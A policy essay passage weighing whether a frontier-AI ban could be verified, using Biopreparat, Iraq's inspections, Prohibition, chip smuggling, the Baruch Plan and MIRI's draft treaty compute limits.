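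The claim that China would want a treaty because it is behind can also support the opposite conclusion. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that China needs arms limitation now because being behind leaves it vulnerable to American attack (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). A government in that position might prefer a treaty that actually restrained both sides, or it might try to skew the terms. Lewis (2026, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*) expects that China may be tempted to negotiate to hamper the United States, and recalls that in talks on conventional arms it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. American negotiators could at least see skewed terms before signing.

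Dodge and Hochberg propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips and the machines that make them. This is hard to reconcile with their view that computing power is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", since export controls also require officials to know where the chips go. They could answer that export controls do some good even if some chips get through, because the controls are meant to preserve a lead. A ban on superintelligence could tolerate far less evasion.

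### Whether inspections would have changed the outcome

Supporters of a ban usually reply that Biopreparat is evidence only against treaties without verification. Iraq is a hard test of this reply, because few inspectors have had wider powers than those who went there after the 1991 Gulf War.

Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the Gulf War ceasefire required it to. By then it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. The Security Council sent inspectors from a special commission, UNSCOM, and the United States lent them U-2 spy planes. Iraqi officials secretly destroyed the weapons before the inspectors could find them, but hoped to restart production later. They disguised their main plant, Al Hakam, as a factory for pesticide and animal feed. Staff had to sign a document accepting execution if they revealed what they had done. Western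 intelligence had missed Al Hakam before the war, so the plant escaped the bombing.

Some inspectors suspected from their first biological inspection that Iraq was lying, but it took them four years to prove it. Iraq's trade ministry had imported about 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria, supposedly for hospitals that could not have used nearly that much. Faced with this discrepancy, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. It admitted having biological weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, defected in August. UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam the next year.

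Smithson, who interviewed dozens of the inspectors, concludes that biological inspections can work, and the evidence supports this with qualifications. The inspectors exposed a programme of about 500 people, far smaller than the Soviet one, and their presence probably kept Iraq from restarting it. But Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, without a veto or nuclear weapons, and a treaty alone would not give inspectors such powers over the United States or China. UNSCOM also took four years, about as long as the time between GPT-4 and today's models, so an AI inspectorate that worked at the same pace could reach the right conclusion too late.

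Suspicion can also persist after a violation has ended. In 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological programme was active and larger than before the Gulf War. Their claim about mobile weapons laboratories came mainly from one defector, and investigators found no active programme after the 2003 invasion. When equipment has both peaceful and military uses, a state that is complying with a ban may be unable to prove it, particularly if it has lied before.

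Governments also tried to add inspections to the BWC. From 1995 to 2001, diplomats in Geneva drafted a protocol under which members would declare their most relevant laboratories, accept occasional visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States had complained about Soviet cheating for twenty years, but it rejected the protocol in July 2001, and negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats and would put at risk the secrets of the country's biodefence programme and drug companies. Inspections under an AI ban could easily face the same two objections, because AI companies also have secrets to protect.

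The verification talks have recovered only slightly. In 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group, and the president of that year's conference said that members could discuss any issue, including compliance and legally binding measures (Dando and Whitby, 2024). In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would pioneer an AI system for verifying the treaty (Fluegel, 2025). Smithson expects that such a system, if it proved useful, would still need inspectors. Proposals to detect weapons programmes with AI remain "largely untested" and are sometimes politically contentious, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026). When the working group met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026, the UN secretary-general told it that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced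 biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

An AI treaty could avoid one of the BWC's difficulties. A limit on chips or on the size of training runs applies whatever the developer intends, so inspectors would still have to find the chips, but they would not have to prove a hostile purpose.

### Drugs and alcohol

The Soviet government protected Biopreparat, but private developers would have no such protection, and their nearest precedent is the illegal drug trade. Few published works on AI use this precedent, which appears mostly in online forum comments. One commenter listed cocaine and heroin, along with Olympic doping, among the bans that do not work. Another warned that restricting the leading companies would leave the field to small, less careful teams, much as black-market dealers replace pharmacies. Ferguson mentions narcotics only to compare the rivalry between AI companies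 to that of mafia families fighting over the drug trade.

The argument from drugs is mainly economic. Making a drug illegal raises its price, because producers and smugglers want compensation for the risk of prison, but many users keep buying. If the price doubles and they buy 30 per cent less, sellers take in 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as much money. The high margins attract new sellers, who replace the ones the police arrest. Production can also move, because it needs little capital. When one government destroys coca fields, farmers elsewhere plant more.

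The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in its 2025 *World Drug Report* that 316 million people used an illegal drug in 2023. That was about 6 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide, up from 5.2 per cent in 2013. Cocaine production rose by about a third in one year, to more than 3,700 tons. Prohibition has not ended drug use, though these figures don't tell us how much there would be without it.

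American alcohol Prohibition (1920 to 1933) is better for that purpose because researchers can compare drinking before, during and after. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel (1991) inferred consumption from arrests for drunkenness, deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis, and admissions to mental hospitals. They estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then recovered within several years to 60 or 70 per cent as illegal suppliers organised. Some of the initial fall may have had other causes, such as wartime restrictions and existing state laws. Angela Dills and Miron (2004) estimated that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by only 10 to 20 per cent.

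Even on the more generous estimate, a law that cut drinking by a third was something of a public health success but failed completely to abolish drinking. A ban on superintelligence might have to prevent its development entirely. But frontier AI also depends on scale in a way that drinking does not. Many small stills can supply a city with whisky, but a thousand computers hidden in separate basements, without fast connections between them, are a poor substitute for one large data centre. A ban that shrank the industry by two-thirds and scattered the rest might therefore stop frontier training altogether, at least while such training needs a great deal of hardware in one place.

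Prohibition also cut beer consumption far more than spirits consumption, because beer is bulky and hard to hide. Illegal AI developers would have a similar reason to look for methods that need fewer chips, and this would gradually reduce the advantage that scale gives the authorities.

The analogy with drugs is closest once a model exists, because police could not recall every copy, just as they cannot seize every gram of cocaine. It is weaker for training a new frontier model, which takes an expensive project that can fail if the authorities find it once. Drug users also need constant resupply, which keeps traffickers in business but gives police many chances to catch them. Someone with a stolen model can keep using it without further deliveries, so police would have fewer such chances.

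### Smuggled chips

AI chips already have a black market. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022, and smugglers have supplied Chinese buyers through companies in third countries. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China this way in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the trade. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

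Dodge and Hochberg cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where their equipment would end up. They also cite a 2024 Reuters review that found eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. The rules at the time did not cover renting chips abroad, so those customers were moving their activity abroad and did not need to smuggle anything.

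The smuggling estimates are the best evidence that opponents of a ban have from AI itself. If the median estimate is right, smugglers moved more chips in one year than the 100,000 that Elon Musk's xAI first installed in its Memphis data centre. But the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's leading chips in 2024, more than three times the median smuggling estimate. The controls seem to have made chips scarcer and more expensive without keeping them out, much as Prohibition did with alcohol.

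Unlike cocaine, smuggled chips come from the legal output of a few companies. Nobody makes advanced chips in a hidden workshop, so a treaty that stopped production, or tracked each chip from the factory, could cut off new supplies, which drug enforcement has never done. It would do little about the millions of chips that customers already own.

Smuggling also depends on the buyers' government. China does not enforce American export law, and a Chinese company that buys a smuggled chip may not be breaking Chinese law. A treaty would change that if Beijing intended to comply, because Chinese police would then be looking for the chips too. If Beijing intended to cheat, the smugglers would be working for a state with closed cities and secret budgets, and Biopreparat would again be the relevant precedent.

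## Whether cheating could be detected and inspection accepted: the Baruch Plan and AI

An AI treaty would be much easier to verify if American and Chinese inspectors could enter each other's data centres, but both governments would have to allow it. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946, when they negotiated unsuccessfully over placing atomic energy under international control. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examined the record of those years for lessons about AI.

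### The negotiations of 1946

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the new United Nations set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. To prepare an American position, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The committee handed the drafting to a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

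The Acheson-Lilienthal report, finished in March, started from the view that inspection alone would not be enough. It proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still operate power reactors, using fuel that the Authority had treated to make it useless for weapons, though such treatment later turned out to be technically impossible. Ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise, because anyone other than the Authority who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, and nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government would gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its own soil.

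President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. He left most mining and refining to private companies, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto in atomic matters. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

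Baruch presented this version on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Historians think Moscow made this offer mainly for propaganda, and by then the Truman administration was also losing interest in a deal. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

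### Why inspection was unacceptable

Any scheme of this kind must take effect in stages, and each stage helps one side more than the other. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, thought the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium deposits. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Baruch was asking Moscow to give up both its advantages immediately, after which Washington would decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto. Baruch fought hardest over the formal veto, which Wallace considered irrelevant because the other members could always go to war with a state that broke the treaty.

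An AI treaty would have a milder version of the staging problem, since the United States and China both have frontier developers and large numbers of chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, all parties would register their larger chip clusters within the same 120 days. Each side could still find the terms unfair, because China would have to stop while it was behind and the United States, as Scher and colleagues concede, would give up its technological lead.

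Even a fairer timetable might not have rescued the talks of 1946. Inspectors who could see enough to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have seen where the Soviet atomic plants were. Several American generals, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, spoke of attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it had the bomb. American planners knew so little about Soviet atomic sites that they struggled to choose targets, and inspection would have given them the locations. The Americans were also keeping secret how few bombs they had, only 13 at the end of 1947.

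The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict between transparency and security helps explain why arms control is so rare. Two rivals can agree only if some level of inspection is enough to reassure one and safe for the other to allow. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any level that would have met both conditions in 1946.

MIRI's proposal faces the same conflict. It would gather AI chips into declared sites, and it lists as an advantage that governments could strike concentrated chips more easily in a crisis. It gives the example of Iran, which agreed in 2015 to keep its working centrifuges at two sites. Israel and the United States bombed both in June 2025. A Chinese general could take the same example as a reason to refuse. Locations are less sensitive than they were in 1946, because intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centres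 are, and the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons. The bigger worry is that inspectors might learn secrets inside, because the same chips may be processing military intelligence or a company's trade secrets.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the Baruch Plan's failure in 1946 had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many American officials wanted to keep the US bomb because the shrinking US army could not defend Europe without it. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Better diplomacy would probably not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or equal military strength between the two countries.

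American officials also worried too little about an arms race because they relied on controlling uranium, much as a ban on frontier AI might rely on controlling chips. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, but they needed only four. He believed the United States and its allies could corner the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that they already controlled 97 per cent of output. He also thought Soviet engineers could not quickly exploit their own low-grade ores. Few people could challenge his estimate because the buying scheme was secret. The positions of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are much better documented than the world's uranium was in 1945, but Chinese factories already make less advanced AI chips, and a government under enough pressure might again find a way around a shortage.

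### How people use the episode

Supporters of a ban can take encouragement from the fact that the United States, while it had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, offered, at least on paper, to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed, and that even officials who care mainly about national power may then support them. But support for international control did not last. Public opinion hardened after newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, and by the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

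ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) presents the Baruch Plan as a missed chance to avoid decades of nuclear near-disasters and blames its failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It recommends building trust first, through verification like that of SALT, the American-Soviet talks that limited missiles in the 1970s. But it makes the Soviet refusal look less reasonable than it was. It does not mention the order of the plan's stages, and it calls giving up sovereignty over arms "largely symbolic", although Soviet leaders had reason to fear that inspections would get their plants bombed. SALT was also easier to verify, because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite without entering the country.

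A sceptic can draw the opposite lesson, that a country that is behind and distrusts the leader will not accept a freeze. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations), predicts this of China without mentioning Baruch, and thinks Beijing's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. If so, open refusal, as in 1946, is the more likely outcome.

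Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warn that nuclear technology is a poor analogy for AI in several ways. Most of the differences make AI harder to control:

- Private companies build it, and it is already in use across the economy.
- Its accident risks are harder to picture than a destroyed city.
- Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops bringing an advantage.
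- Outsiders can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than progress in AI.

Zaidi and Dafoe also list some differences that favour agreement. Today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that these powers' interests conflicted less. That judgement looks weaker after four years of American chip controls.

They add that the 1946 talks are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore give the outcome little weight and draw most of their lessons from how officials reasoned and reacted. ControlAI and the sceptic both base their readings mainly on the outcome.

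### What inspectors could see

The argument that cheating on an AI treaty would be visible depends on hardware. MIRI's drafters note that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, that only two or three of its plants probably make most AI chips, and that two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory these chips need. A data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because it is large and needs a lot of electricity. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find sites a tenth as large.

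Anthropic was much less confident in June 2026. In its *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose inputs. They also see an enormous incentive to cheat quietly, because whoever continued while the others paused could take the lead. Anthropic still expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

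These positions conflict less than they seem to, because MIRI's claim is mostly about finding a data centre and Anthropic's is about knowing what happens inside it. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. MIRI would therefore put inspectors on site, with cameras and instruments to measure power use and network traffic. The inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's description of it. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth than running a finished model. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that could reliably report their own use might take another two to five years to develop.

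Past arms control suggests that two properties of a technology affect how easy this kind of inspection is to agree on. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they see more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

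Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, and rivals have limited them. Warships and aircraft have many uses but are also easy to recognise, so governments could check limits on them without much intrusion. Civilian and military nuclear work look alike, but nuclear technology is specialised enough that many states have tolerated intrusive inspections. Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian technology and are widely used, and attempts to control such technologies have almost always failed.

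AI as a whole belongs with cyber weapons. Very large training runs may be closer to nuclear technology, because they happen at relatively few sites and inspectors enforcing a size limit would only have to distinguish training from a data centre's other work. MIRI's draft would allow less invasive checks at military and intelligence sites to protect unrelated secrets, which would make those sites the obvious place to hide a project.

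Critics of the nuclear comparison object that chips have far more uses than uranium. In bulk, uranium is useful for little except bombs and power stations, so inspectors can follow it from the mine to the reactor without watching anyone who uses the electricity. Chips are general-purpose tools, so inspectors have to look into people's work to find out what the chips are being used for. An agency that controlled chips as tightly as uranium would therefore, they argue, intrude on the whole economy and could easily abuse its power.

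This is a fair objection to monitoring data centres, which handle work for millions of people, but it applies less to computers at home. MIRI would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Consumer hardware might still need controls, however. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concedes that if production of consumer hardware grew enough, one buyer might quietly gather the equivalent of 5 to 10 per cent of all such hardware in 2026. As a possible remedy, it describes governments capping production with tradable permits or having consumer chips redesigned so that they could not train AI, which would affect ordinary buyers.

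### How far a hidden cluster could get

MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance and could do smaller ones freely. Further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect would be capped at 10^23. These limits are deliberately strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is over the 10^24 cap.

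The largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100-equivalents, can perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. To reach the main limit it would need:

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

This assumes that the chips never sit idle. The calculation also gives two years if the chips achieve half their top speed but use a less precise number format that doubles it.

The limit on existing models, 10^23 operations, is easier to break. The same cluster would reach it in 73 days, so someone who had downloaded an open model could exceed it without owning enough chips to require monitoring.

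Larger clusters would be faster but easier to find:

| H100-equivalents | Prospects of finding the site, in the drafters' judgement | Time to reach 10^24 operations at full use |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | May become quite difficult below this size | 4 months |
| 16 | No monitoring required | 2 years |

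Sites with between about 100 and a few thousand chips are the most difficult, because they might stay hidden long enough to break the limit. The drafters set the limit below the level at which they expected models trained with 2025 methods to become dangerous, so breaking it would not be an immediate catastrophe. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, which is closer to what leading companies were using in 2025.

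Better algorithms would shrink that safety margin. Suppose the computation needed to get the same result fell by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take less than 10^24 after about 4.2 years. A developer could then train it without exceeding the limit, and the hidden site could do so in 12 days. The treaty's agency could lower the limit, but it would then have to look for ever smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find.

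For this reason MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips, kinds of AI that might need fewer chips, and methods for spreading training across many sites. A hundred separate clusters of 16 chips, if they could work together without losing speed, would perform 10^24 operations in about a week. Linking them would violate the draft, but enforcing that rule would require someone to detect the link.

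Research is harder to police than large-scale training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic advances used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

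There are also reasons to expect less cheating. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger, more visible clusters to test them. Most researchers would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years in the example would become at least 42. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas.

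Scher's guess may not hold once AI systems can do the research themselves, and Scher thinks they could be doing much or all of it by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but very few people. Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence the best means of exposing covert projects. The West learned about Biopreparat from a defector, but an automated laboratory might have only a few people who could defect.
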